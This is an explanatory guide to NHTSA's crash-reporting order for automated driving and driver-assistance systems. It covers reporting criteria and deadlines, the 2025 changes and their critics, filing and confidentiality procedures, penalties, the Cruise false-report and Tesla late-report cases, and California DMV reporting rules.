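At 60 mph, a car covers about half a mile in 30 seconds. NHTSA keeps the window that long to allow for the time it takes to hand over control and for "mode confusion", in which a driver is mistaken about whether the system is on. The agency also wants to be able to compare new reports with old ones. In its comment on the order, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) asked for 5 seconds instead, to match the window in a UN regulation that European authorities apply. A 5-second window would leave out crashes in which a driver takes control 12 seconds before impact but has not yet grasped the situation. NHTSA cited no study to support the 30-second window and invited research on its length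 for the planned regulation.

### Notice from any source

Notice means information about an actual or alleged crash, from any source and in any form. NHTSA lists vehicle data, test reports, media reports, customer complaints, claims and lawsuits as examples. A company has notice even if it has not verified the facts or does not believe them. The only exception is a company that learned of the crash solely from another company's report under the order and has nothing materially different to add.

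Some commenters wanted a verification step before filing, but NHTSA refused because it would delay the reports. After filing, a company must report material new information it receives, but NHTSA does not require it to look for more.

A company can therefore know little about its own vehicles' crashes, especially those of privately owned Level 2 cars. Consumer Reports (2026), a comment from the non-profit product tester, gives examples from an NTSB investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed that programme to send crash data.

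Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to require any manufacturer with the technical means to receive the data to identify crashes. The agency answered that notice of a crash can already come from any source, not only data sent by the vehicle. A company therefore cannot ignore a newspaper story about a crash because its own systems showed nothing. But this answer does not address Consumer Reports' complaint about companies that could learn of crashes but have not arranged to.

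### Severity

A report is due within five days if the crash involved any of the following:

- a death;
- the transport of anyone to hospital for medical treatment;
- a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user;
- an air bag firing;
- the towing away of a vehicle, if the company's own vehicle has an ADS.

Whether a crash must be reported does not depend on which vehicle the casualty was in, which air bag deployed or which car needed towing. A vulnerable road user is anyone not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so the term covers motorcyclists as well as pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users.

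If none of the five applies, a Level 2 crash needs no report. An ADS crash still needs a monthly report if it damaged property and either of these is true:

- the company can reasonably expect the damage to exceed $1,000;
- the damage is likely to be $1,000 or less, but the company's vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

In each example in the table, the crash happened on a public road, the system was engaged and the company has notice. If a row does not mention one of the five-day criteria, that criterion was not met.

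| What happened | What decides it | Report |
|---|---|---|
| A car runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi, causing $600 of damage | Low damage, two vehicles, and the robotaxi struck nothing | None |
| The same collision causes $1,400 of damage | Damage above $1,000, whoever was at fault | Monthly |
| The same collision, and the other driver goes to hospital by ambulance | Hospital transport of anyone | Five days |
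| A robotaxi scrapes a parked car, causing $400 of damage | Low damage, but the robotaxi did the striking | Monthly |
| A safety driver takes over from an ADS 12 seconds before a crash, and a tow truck removes the car | ADS engaged within 30 seconds; tow-away | Five days |
| A tow truck removes a Level 2 car after a crash | Tow-away counts only for a vehicle with an ADS | None |
| An ADS brakes hard, allegedly causing two other cars to collide, and an air bag fires in one of them | Alleged contribution; air bag in any vehicle | Five days |
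| The same collision without the air bag, causing $700 of damage | Low damage; the ADS vehicle was neither alone nor the striker | None |

Crashes are harder to classify when they involve one of the few cars that offer both a Level 3 and a Level 2 feature. The tow-away criterion applies to a vehicle "equipped with" an ADS, whereas the monthly criteria require the ADS to have been engaged. Read literally, the tow-away criterion covers a crash in one of these cars even if only the Level 2 feature was on.

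The order also does not specify whether a stationary vehicle has "struck" a cyclist who rides into its side. Filing within five days is safer, since an unnecessary report takes only a few hours of work.

The $1,000 test refers to "the property damage" without limiting it to one vehicle, so it most naturally means the total damage. An ADS vehicle can easily exceed that threshold because, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out, a small knock to a car covered in sensors may well cost more than $1,000 to repair. Injuries have no monthly category, so if a paramedic treats a passenger at the roadside and nobody goes to hospital, the injury alone does not make the crash reportable.

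### Counting the days

A company must report a serious crash within five calendar days of receiving notice of it, even if the deadline falls on a weekend or federal holiday. A company that receives notice on Monday 30 November 2026, for example, must file by Saturday 5 December. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked for five business days, which would have moved that deadline to Monday 7 December. NHTSA declined, noting that companies can file early and correct or complete the report later.

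Monthly reports are due on the 15th of the month after the company receives notice of the crash. If notice of a minor ADS crash arrives on 30 November, the report is due on 15 December. If it arrives on 1 December, the report is due on 15 January, so the company has 45 days instead of 15. When the 15th is not a business day, the deadline moves to the next business day. Because 15 November 2026 was a Sunday, reports on crashes that companies learned of in October were due on Monday 16 November.

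New facts can move a crash from the monthly reporting deadline to the five-day one. Suppose a company hears on 30 November that its robotaxi has dented a van, and plans to file a monthly report by 15 December. On Thursday 3 December it learns that an ambulance took the van's driver to hospital. The five days start when the company has notice of both the crash and a fact that meets a severity criterion, so they start on 3 December and end on Tuesday 8 December.

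A company that has filed a five-day report must update it if the company learns something materially new about any of nine fields on the form, including the highest injury severity alleged, air bag status and the narrative. The update is due on the 15th of the following month. Monthly reports need no updates unless new information means the crash requires a five-day report.

### How the criteria changed

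NHTSA issued the original order on 29 June 2021 and replaced it on 12 August with the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). According to Inside Global Tech, the amendment did not change the substance, so the table treats the two orders as one. The middle column comes from NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023).

| | 2021 | In effect from 15 May 2023 | In effect from 16 June 2025 |
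|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital transport | 1 day, update on day 10 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | Involved: 1 day, update on day 10 | Involved: 1 day, update on day 10 | Struck: 5 days |
| Air bag fired | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away | ADS and Level 2: 1 day, update on day 10 | ADS and Level 2: 5 days | ADS only: 5 days |
| Other ADS crashes | All, monthly | All, monthly | Monthly if damage is above $1,000, or the ADS vehicle was alone or the striker |
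| Nothing new to report | Monthly report saying so | Monthly report saying so | No report |
| Two companies responsible for one vehicle | Both report | Both report | One reports, unless the other has materially different information |
| "Engaged" | Not defined | Includes failed attempts | Includes failed attempts |

The industry had sought the slower track for tow-aways early on, according to Walters and Watkins (2023) in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, a note by the law firm Ballard Spahr. A developer may have a test vehicle towed for reasons unrelated to the crash's severity, and under the 2021 order such a crash had the same one-day deadline as a fatal one.

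NHTSA made larger changes in 2025, including dropping the one-day report. It reasoned that companies had to keep staff available at all hours, including weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Commenters added that reports written within a day were more likely to contain mistakes. NHTSA also found that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, though the order does not require them to. A company may now wait until the fifth day to tell the agency about a death.

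NHTSA dropped duplicate reports because they added little and sometimes made it unclear whether a second report described a new crash. It added the $1,000 threshold and removed Level 2 tow-aways to focus on the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations. It has not published figures showing how many investigations used each kind.

The narrower test for vulnerable road users has attracted less attention than the other cuts to reporting. Until 2025, a crash met the test if a pedestrian or cyclist had allegedly contributed to it, for example by stepping into the road. If a robotaxi swerved around that pedestrian and hit a lamp post, the report was due in one day. The same crash now requires only a monthly report, provided that no air bag deployed, nobody went to hospital and the car drove away. If a Level 2 car did the same, no report is due, although how a system responds to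 a person in the road is among the most important things to know about it.

### The burden on companies

NHTSA estimates that the 2025 version takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down 39 percent from 31,319. Eliminating whole categories of work accounts for 5,639 of the hours saved. The agency expects 9,574 reports a year at about two hours each, made up of an hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and an information manager. It estimates the labour cost at about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $250 a report.

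| Report | Expected per year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, five-day | 3,704 | 7,396 |
| Level 2, update | 333 | 688 |
| ADS, five-day | 2,810 | 5,628 |
| ADS, update | 112 | 268 |
| ADS, monthly | 2,615 | 5,226 |

Setting up accounts for new companies accounts for the remaining two hours.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls the estimate far too low. NHTSA counts only the reports it receives, but a manufacturer has to review every crash it hears about to find out whether it is reportable. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers sent the agency an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year about deaths, injuries and property damage under the early warning rules. Not all of those involved driver assistance, but the share is growing. By the Alliance's count, about half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year offered hands-on Level 2 steering.

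This is a fair objection to the method. If a manufacturer spent just 15 minutes checking each of 18,000 crashes against the order, the checks would add 4,500 hours, nearly a quarter of NHTSA's total. The agency replied that its figures are averages and that many reports are straightforward, but this does not account for the time companies spend reviewing crashes they do not report.

NHTSA's estimate of 5,425 ADS crashes a year may be too high. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, an NHTSA presentation, counted 1,493 unique crashes with a Level 4 or 5 system engaged in the four years to June 2025, or about 370 a year. Fleets are growing, and one crash could previously produce several reports, which may explain some of the difference. But the estimate is more than 14 times the earlier average, even though it applies to an order with narrower criteria.

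### What critics say the 2025 changes lost

In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed the survival of the order, which advisers to the incoming administration had reportedly wanted to scrap. It objected most to the amendment dropping towing as a reason to report a Level 2 crash, and said the amendment did nothing about companies that had "drastically underreported" crashes. A car can need towing without an air bag deploying, for instance after sliding along a barrier. If nobody goes to the hospital, NHTSA will now learn of such a Level 2 crash only if the owner complains or the press reports it.

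The other main complaint concerns minor ADS crashes. AAMVA represents the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles. Its *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) argues that the new monthly test in effect filters crashes by fault. Even when another car hits an ADS vehicle, the ADS may have failed to detect that car coming or to move out of its way. A pattern of such crashes could reveal a defect before anyone gets hurt, though a single crash proves little.

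AAMVA overstates the loss of crash reports because it reads the monthly test as requiring both damage above $1,000 and an ADS vehicle that was the only vehicle involved or struck something. Either condition is enough, so a robotaxi hit from behind with $1,400 of damage is still reportable. A crash falls outside the test only when the damage is $1,000 or less, another vehicle was involved and the ADS vehicle struck nothing.

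NHTSA says it designed the limits to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary ADS vehicle. It accepts that automation can contribute to these crashes, but considers "fender benders" less likely to yield anything it can act on. However, the limits also apply when the ADS vehicle is moving. If an ADS brakes for a shadow in moving traffic and the car behind hits it, causing $800 of damage, the crash does not have to be reported. Needless braking is a software fault, and its most likely result is a rear-end collision. If enough of these crashes happen, some will cause more than $1,000 of damage or injure someone and so be reported, but NHTSA will see the pattern later than it would have before 2025.

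The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) has the opposite complaint, that the order collects too many trivial events. For a study of Level 4 vehicles, it discarded 25 percent of the unique records because the incident happened off public roads, the vehicle was under manual control or there was no crash. It judged 78 percent of the rest less severe than the crashes people typically report to the police, which left about one in six of the unique records. Some of the manual-control cases may have been valid reports, since the order covers the 30 seconds after a handover. IIHS was unsure whether the 2025 thresholds would bring the data into line with police reports, and suggested a shorter form for minor crashes if NHTSA wants them for finding defects. That would meet much of AAMVA's concern with less work for companies, but NHTSA has said it will keep the order as it is until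 it writes the regulation.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants NHTSA to go further and end Level 2 reporting, arguing that early warning reports and owners' complaints would still supply data. But NHTSA issued the order partly because early warning reports were not enough.

### What the order never covers

The order covers only events that involve a physical impact, so companies do not have to report near misses or successful emergency stops. Some commenters asked NHTSA to include both, but the agency refused because of the extra work for companies. Until a system hits somebody, the reports don't show whether it often comes within inches of cyclists or gives them plenty of room.

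The order also doesn't require companies to report traffic violations or stalled vehicles unless they lead to a crash. This exempts a robotaxi that runs a red light, drives on the wrong side of the road, passes a stopped school bus, or stalls in an intersection and blocks traffic for an hour without a crash.

In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* describes the warning as covering police, fire engines and ambulances. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance may contribute to a death, but the order requires no report if no vehicle hits anything. NHTSA can still learn of such events from complaints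 and the press, and can open an investigation without a crash, but it cannot use the order's reports to count these events or compare companies.

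## Filing the report, and what happens when it is late or false

Companies file all their crash reports through NHTSA's Incident Report Portal. Each person who files needs a separate account, even within the same company. A company without an account has to email the agency's help desk and wait for an invitation. NHTSA advises doing this as early as possible, because a company that first applies after a serious crash spends part of its five-day reporting window waiting. Sending the agency a question about the form does not extend the deadline.

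### Filling in the form

If a robotaxi knocks down a cyclist on the evening of Monday 30 November 2026 and its operator learns of the crash immediately from the car's data, the report is due by Saturday 5 December. To file it, an employee logs in to the portal, selects "Create a New Submission" and chooses a report type, "5-Day" or "Monthly", which determines the fields that appear. The portal requires an answer in every field, and some answers limit the choices in others. The employee can save a draft, but nobody can edit a report once it is submitted.

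The main fields cover:

- **the vehicle**, with its make, model, model year and vehicle identification number (VIN);
- **the automation**, including the version of the feature, the type of system engaged and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain;
- **the crash**, including the type of road, the surface, the vehicle's movement beforehand, the object it hit, the damage and the air bags;
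- **the evidence**, including the source that told the company about the crash, the data available and any police investigation;
- **the narrative**, a written account of what happened.

A company that does not know which type of system was engaged can answer "Unknown, see Narrative". NHTSA leaves these reports out of its charts and publishes them in a separate file from the ADS and Level 2 crashes, so most readers do not see them.

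NHTSA wants the narrative to cover what happened before, during and after the crash. A full account of the cyclist crash would give the car's direction and speed, when it braked, where the cyclist ended up, and every movement the car made until its final stop. "The vehicle made contact with a cyclist" would cover only the crash itself.

### When a fact is missing, new or wrong

By 5 December, the operator may not know how badly the cyclist is hurt or whether anyone has saved security video from the street. It must still file on time, give the information it has, and state why it cannot answer the rest. Acceptable reasons are that it does not have the information or that a law requires it to withhold it. The operator can therefore comply with the order by filing an incomplete report on the fifth day, but not by waiting until the eighth day to file a complete one.

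Later information requires an update to a five-day report if it is materially new or different for any of nine fields.

| Field | Example of new information |
|---|---|
| VIN | A customer who complained without giving a VIN now supplies it |
| Engagement status | Logs show that a Level 2 system, first reported as unknown, was on |
| Source | A lawsuit arrives about a crash the company knew of only from the press |
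| Highest severity alleged | An injured person dies |
| Damage to the company's vehicle | A workshop finds a bent frame behind a scratched bumper |
| The vehicle's movement before the crash | Video shows it changing lanes, though the report had it going straight |
| Air bags in any vehicle | The police report mentions an air bag that fired in the other car |
| Data availability | The company recovers video it had thought lost |
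| Narrative | A witness describes something the car did after the impact |

Because the narrative is on this list, a company may have to report a change even when the field it affects is not listed. The operational design domain is not among the nine fields, so a company that later finds its car was outside its domain does not have to update the report for that field alone. But if the finding changes the account of why the car crashed, the company must update the narrative.

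If the operator learns on 10 December that the cyclist has died, it has until 15 January to file the update. The portal copies the latest version for the employee to amend and submit, and the new version must be complete without referring to the old one. NHTSA expects 9 percent of Level 2 reports and 4 percent of five-day ADS reports to need updates. The difference is plausible because a carmaker often starts with only a customer's account, while a robotaxi operator starts with its own logs.

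Companies follow a different procedure to correct a mistake in a submitted report. They should email NHTSA as soon as possible with the report's ID, note the correction in an updated report, and, if necessary, ask the help desk to replace the faulty version. This procedure covers facts that a company had when it filed but left out, which the update rule does not clearly cover.

### When several companies are responsible

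If the operator in the example runs another developer's software on a third company's car, one report will usually cover all three companies, but all three are still at risk if nobody files. It is safer to get the partner's report ID, the number the portal assigns to each report, before the five days run out than to rely on a promise that the partner will file.

The software developer would have to file its own report if, for example, it knew that a remote assistant had sent the car an instruction just before the impact and the operator's report did not mention it. NHTSA encourages the company that files second to put the first report's ID in its narrative so that the agency does not mistake one crash for two.

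### Asking for confidentiality

NHTSA intends to publish most of what companies file, apart from personal information. Companies may claim confidential business information, meaning information whose disclosure would harm their business, in only three fields: the version of the automation feature, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. NHTSA reasons that the police and its own crash databases already make the other kinds of information widely available.

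In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential under the Freedom of Information Act when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. NHTSA's order expressly gives no such assurance for the other fields.

Claiming confidentiality takes two steps, the first of which is in the form. The employee ticks a box beside each field the claim covers. If that includes the software version or operational design domain, the portal automatically brackets the answer and hides it in the public version. In the narrative, the employee has to type brackets around the specific words to be withheld. Without these brackets, the claim is invalid even if the box is ticked, and NHTSA may publish the whole narrative.

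The second step is an email to NHTSA's Office of the Chief Counsel, with the company's name and the report IDs in the subject line. One email can cover all the reports that a company submits at the same time. It must contain:

- a letter with the supporting information that NHTSA's confidentiality regulation, 49 CFR Part 512, requires;
- a signed certificate in the form the regulation prescribes;
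- the full report, marked as confidential;
- the redacted version for the public.

NHTSA tells companies to claim confidentiality only for the specific information that the law protects. But it withholds any text a company brackets as confidential until the chief counsel rules on the claim, so even a broad claim keeps information from the public in the meantime. Tesla, for example, has withheld its narratives this way. NHTSA's investigators can still read the full text.

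### The penalties in the order

A company that does not report on time, fully and truthfully risks a civil penalty. Each violation can cost it as much as $27,874 a day, and the maximum for a string of connected violations is $139,356,994. At the full daily rate, it would take about 5,000 days of violations to reach that maximum, such as one report almost 14 years late or 100 reports each 50 days late. NHTSA can also ask the Department of Justice to sue for the missing answers.

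Those figures come from the April 2025 order. The government adjusts such maximums for inflation, and the current ones are in 49 CFR 578.6. NHTSA still used the same two amounts in a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the American website Electrek.

When NHTSA amended the order in 2025, it reserved the right to enforce the earlier versions. A company that took a week to report a fatal crash in 2022 could therefore still face enforcement under the one-day rule that applied then.

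### Cruise and the crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise was a San Francisco robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. Its case is the best documented example of a false report under the order. Anyone who watched the video to the end could easily see what the report left out.

A hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing against a red light near Market and Fifth streets and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, according to Local News Matters (2024). The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. The car stopped, but its detection system did not register that she was there, so it tried to pull over to the side of the road. It dragged her about 20 feet at about 7 mph, according to Engadget's *GM’s Cruise fined $1.5 million for omitting details*. She survived with severe injuries.

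The impacts and the pull-over that followed differ greatly in what they tell a defect investigator. A human driver caused the first impact, and the ADS had little time to avoid the second. The ADS itself decided to pull over after the car had stopped. Cruise's first two reports described the impacts, for which the ADS was less responsible, and omitted the pull-over.

The table combines NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, signed in September 2024, and the account that federal prosecutors published two months later.

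| Date in 2023 | What Cruise gave NHTSA | Was the dragging in it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, morning | A spoken summary by videoconference | No |
| 3 October, same meeting | A video of the crash | Yes, but that portion failed to play |
| 3 October, before the written report | A copy of the full video | Yes |
| 3 October, afternoon | The one-day report | No |
| 11 October | The ten-day report | No |
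| 3 November | An updated report | Yes, for the first time in a report |

NHTSA alleged that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both incomplete reports. When it announced the order, NHTSA said it had found the omission by watching the video, which it had requested from Cruise. By the time the company corrected the record, California had withdrawn Cruise's permission to run driverless cars.

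Cruise's best defence was that it had hidden nothing, because NHTSA received the video before the report. That does count against a planned cover-up. But the order requires a written description with good reason, since analysts who compare hundreds of crashes work from the reports, and the public does not get the video. If nobody at NHTSA had watched the recording to the end, the agency's file would have shown only that the robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian whom another car had thrown in front of it, and not that it then dragged the pedestrian.

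#### What the investigations concluded

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published its findings in January 2024. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Staff had intended to rely on the video to show the dragging, and did not describe it aloud when the connection failed. The firm did not find that staff had intended to mislead the regulators.

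Federal prosecutors took a harder view and charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise admitted the charge and, under a deferred prosecution agreement, paid a $500,000 fine and took on a safety compliance programme with annual reports. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the offence includes intent to "influence" an investigation, which requires less than a plan to deceive.

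The prosecutors gave Cruise credit for its internal inquiry, for sharing some legally privileged documents, and for the departure of the employees it had identified as responsible.

#### The consent order

Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million in the civil settlement. The consent order gives no basis for the amount, but it is close to today's maximum daily penalty multiplied by the number of days the reports stayed uncorrected. The one-day report stayed uncorrected for 31 days and the ten-day report for 23, which comes to about $1,505,000 for the 54 days. The match may be a coincidence, since the maximum was slightly lower in 2024 and the settlement released Cruise from penalties for all its earlier reports.

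Cruise told NHTSA that it had reviewed those earlier reports and amended four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, to add details about what the ADS had done. This suggests that Cruise habitually wrote too little about the software. The settlement also treated the omissions as a habit, requiring Cruise to submit a plan for improving its procedures and training so that its reports would describe the role or performance of the ADS objectively.

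For a base term of two years, Cruise also had to send NHTSA information that the Standing General Order does not collect from anyone:

- the number of vehicles it ran and the miles they drove in each zip code, with or without a safety operator;
- software updates likely to affect how the ADS drove;
- known traffic violations, including ones that brought no citation;
- the measures and benchmarks it used to decide whether to expand or cut back its service.

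An outsider judging any robotaxi fleet would want these records, among others. NHTSA learned little from them in this case because General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, less than three months after the order took effect.

#### The check that would have caught it

A reviewer who had not drafted the narrative could have caught the omission in a few minutes by watching the complete recording and checking that the text included each time the car started or stopped. The reviewer would have found two stops in the video and only one in the draft. This check requires the recording up to the car's final stop. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) describes a segment for California regulators that ended at the first stop, and a reviewer with only that clip would have approved the report.

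The order then in force required Cruise to report again on the tenth day, and Cruise repeated the omission, so a second scheduled filing was no substitute for such a check. NHTSA dropped the ten-day report in 2025, and the Cruise case gives little reason to think that was a mistake.

### Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query into Tesla because the company had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). An audit query is an inquiry into whether a company is meeting its legal duties. Most of the crashes had to be reported within one or five days of notice. According to NHTSA's opening summary, many of the late reports arrived in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said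 it had fixed.

Comparing the date of a crash with the date of its report shows the delay. NHTSA attached a list of 123 reports to its first set of questions, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent on 25 September. The report numbers also show the batching. For example, the list includes ten of the eleven numbers from 9686 to 9696, as one would expect if someone had filed them one after another. NHTSA publishes only the month and year of each date, so the public can detect a report that is three months late but usually not one that is three days late.

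If all 123 reports were late and the violations formed one related series, an average delay of 41 days would reach the $139 million maximum. Whether they were late depends on when Tesla had notice.

#### When did Tesla know?

The deadline runs from the day a company receives information about a crash, which works badly for a company that learns of crashes through an automatic data feed. If a car's transmitter failed and no data reached Tesla, Tesla can argue that it had no notice. If the data reached Tesla's servers but a search failed to find it, Tesla had received the information even though no employee had seen it, and the deadline had arguably passed.

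NHTSA's questions to Tesla follow this distinction. It asked for the date of first notice of each crash, the date the first employee learned of it, every outage since August 2021 that might have affected reporting, and any faults in the cars' communication modules. It also asked about the "source" field, where Tesla had sometimes entered "Internal Data Process Review", which suggests that staff found the crash by reviewing data the company already held. Other entries included a data privacy request and a verbal notification from an employee. Tesla's cars can report their own crashes, so these are unusual ways for the company to learn of one.

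In October NHTSA replaced the questions with a revised *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). In its September letter, the agency had asked Tesla to list every reportable crash it knew of from customers' claims but had not reported. NHTSA dropped that demand and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own vehicle data does not support. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. Tesla blamed the crash on a drunk driver, according to a headline NHTSA cited from the British newspaper The Independent.

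The order is unclear about unsupported claims that the automation was in use. A company must treat an alleged crash or injury as notice without verifying it, but the order does not expressly state the same for an alleged use of the automation. A company whose logs show the system was off could argue that no report is due, whatever the plaintiff claims. NHTSA's guidance suggests otherwise, since it requires a report whether or not the company agrees with the information it received. If the company's reading prevailed, it could use its own data to decide which disputed crashes to report, even though the reliability of that data was in question in this audit.

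#### The outcome so far

Tesla sent its initial response on 21 November 2025 and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential permanently. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), it argued that disclosure would show competitors how it collects data and investigates incidents, and that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand. It also relied on the *Argus Leader* ruling, claiming that NHTSA had a long history of treating this kind of information as confidential. That argument is stronger here than it would be for a crash report, because NHTSA has refused to assure confidentiality for most crash report fields.

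NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding, penalty or closing decision since then. Tesla's statement that it has fixed the problem therefore has no independent confirmation, and Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the details an outsider would need to test it.

#### Checks for an automatic feed

A broken feed is harder to notice than a false narrative because it produces nothing to read. A company that relies on a feed can test each step between the car and the report. The table lists the failures NHTSA asked Tesla about.

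| Step | Possible failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The car sends crash data | A faulty communication module | Compare crash records with air bag repairs, insurance claims and owners' complaints |
| The company's servers receive it | An interruption in the data flow | Raise an alarm when the daily number of records falls far below normal |
| Software searches for reportable crashes | A failed database query, or a data source that misses incidents | Run a known crash through the search every day and confirm that it comes out |
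| Staff file the report | A delay after the alert | Record the dates of the crash, the notice and the report, and review the longest gaps each week |

The first check takes the most work, but it is the only one of the four that would find crashes the car never transmitted. It matters most for severe crashes, in which the impact may destroy the transmitter. NHTSA's first letter excluded transmitters destroyed this way from its question about faulty modules, because the agency wanted to know about parts that had failed to work as designed. To find these crashes, a company has to search the records of body shops, insurers and the police.

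## Reports that states require

A company that has filed its federal report may also have to file several reports with the state where the crash happened. California requires the most reports. Two agencies there license robotaxis, and each collects its own data. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated vehicle may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers.

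California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means operating outside a test programme. It formally proposed new regulations in April 2025, revised them twice and adopted them on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. The new regulations change almost every report that the department receives.

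### The collision report

Under the old rule, set out in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions*, a company testing vehicles had ten days to report, on state form OL 316, any collision that injured or killed someone or damaged property, however slightly. The rule did not apply to deployed vehicles, so Waymo, which drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, did not have to tell the DMV about crashes involving its deployed cars. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV received crash data on deployed vehicles anyway.

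The new rule, which took effect on 28 April 2026, adopts the federal criteria and extends the reporting duty to all three permits. For every crash in California that is reportable under the Standing General Order, the company must send the DMV the full federal report as a spreadsheet by the federal deadline.

If NHTSA rescinds its order, companies must keep reporting to California under the June 2025 version. If NHTSA only amends the order, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to follow the amended version, but California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* has no such wording. A company with both testing and deployment permits could have to apply two sets of criteria. California also still requires a report from companies that had no collisions, which NHTSA stopped requiring in 2025.

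Because the DMV's criteria now match the federal ones, it no longer receives reports of some minor crashes. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, used a language model to extract data from 970 California reports dated between October 2014 and March 2026. The largest group, 266 reports or 27.4 percent, were of rear-end crashes involving a stopped automated vehicle. The DMV now gets no report of such a crash if it causes $1,000 of damage or less and meets none of the five-day criteria.

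For the remaining crashes, the department can ask for much more than the federal form contains. It may require the braking and steering commands that the ADS issued, camera footage showing the objects it was tracking, and sensor data from the 30 seconds before the collision, which California already requires companies to store.

### The disengagement report

Until 2026, companies testing in California also filed an annual disengagement report. It listed the miles driven in autonomous mode, each time that mode had to be switched off, and why. The last reports covered more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

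A disengagement was a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For a car without a driver, it was a deactivation needed to protect the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

Deciding whether safety "required" a disengagement takes judgement. If a test driver takes over near a school crossing, nobody can be sure whether that prevented a collision. A company that trains its drivers to intervene early will report more disengagements than one whose drivers wait, although its testing may well be safer. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will report fewer than one that tests downtown. Miles per disengagement is therefore a poor way to compare two companies' systems.

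California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department dropped the disengagement report because it included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The industry had collectively opposed expanding the report. But the old definition of a disengagement, read strictly, did not cover routine interventions, so the problem may have been partly how companies and the department applied it.

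The argument for the disengagement report is that it recorded problems before they led to crashes, and that a company's own trend on the same streets is somewhat informative. A crash in October 2021 illustrates the first point. The software in a Pony.ai test vehicle could mistake a tiny rounding error for a mismatch in the car's location and shut itself down. The car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of a shutdown. Any earlier shutdowns of the same kind would have counted as disengagements even if they did no harm.

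The replacement keeps the part of the definition about failures. Companies must report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, defined as a malfunction that stops the ADS from reliably doing its share of the driving. They may not omit a failure even if a simulation predicted a harmless outcome. A driver might also brake because software that is working as designed misjudges a cyclist's path. This probably does not count as a malfunction, though such interventions may be the most useful to know about.

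### What companies report now

California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to companies, sets out the new schedule. Monthly reports began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September.

| Report | Test vehicles | Deployed vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines |
| Miles driven in autonomous mode | Monthly | Quarterly |
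| Immobilisations | Monthly, if driverless | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| System failures | Monthly, if a test driver is aboard | Quarterly, Level 3 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | None |

Quarterly reports are due on the last day of March, June, September and December. The first report covers July to September and is due on September 30, the day that quarter ends.

An immobilisation occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The report includes how long the stop lasted and whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. Previously, the DMV learned of such stops only through social media and the press. A robotaxi that waits ten minutes at a dark traffic signal and then drives on by itself does not seem to meet the definition.

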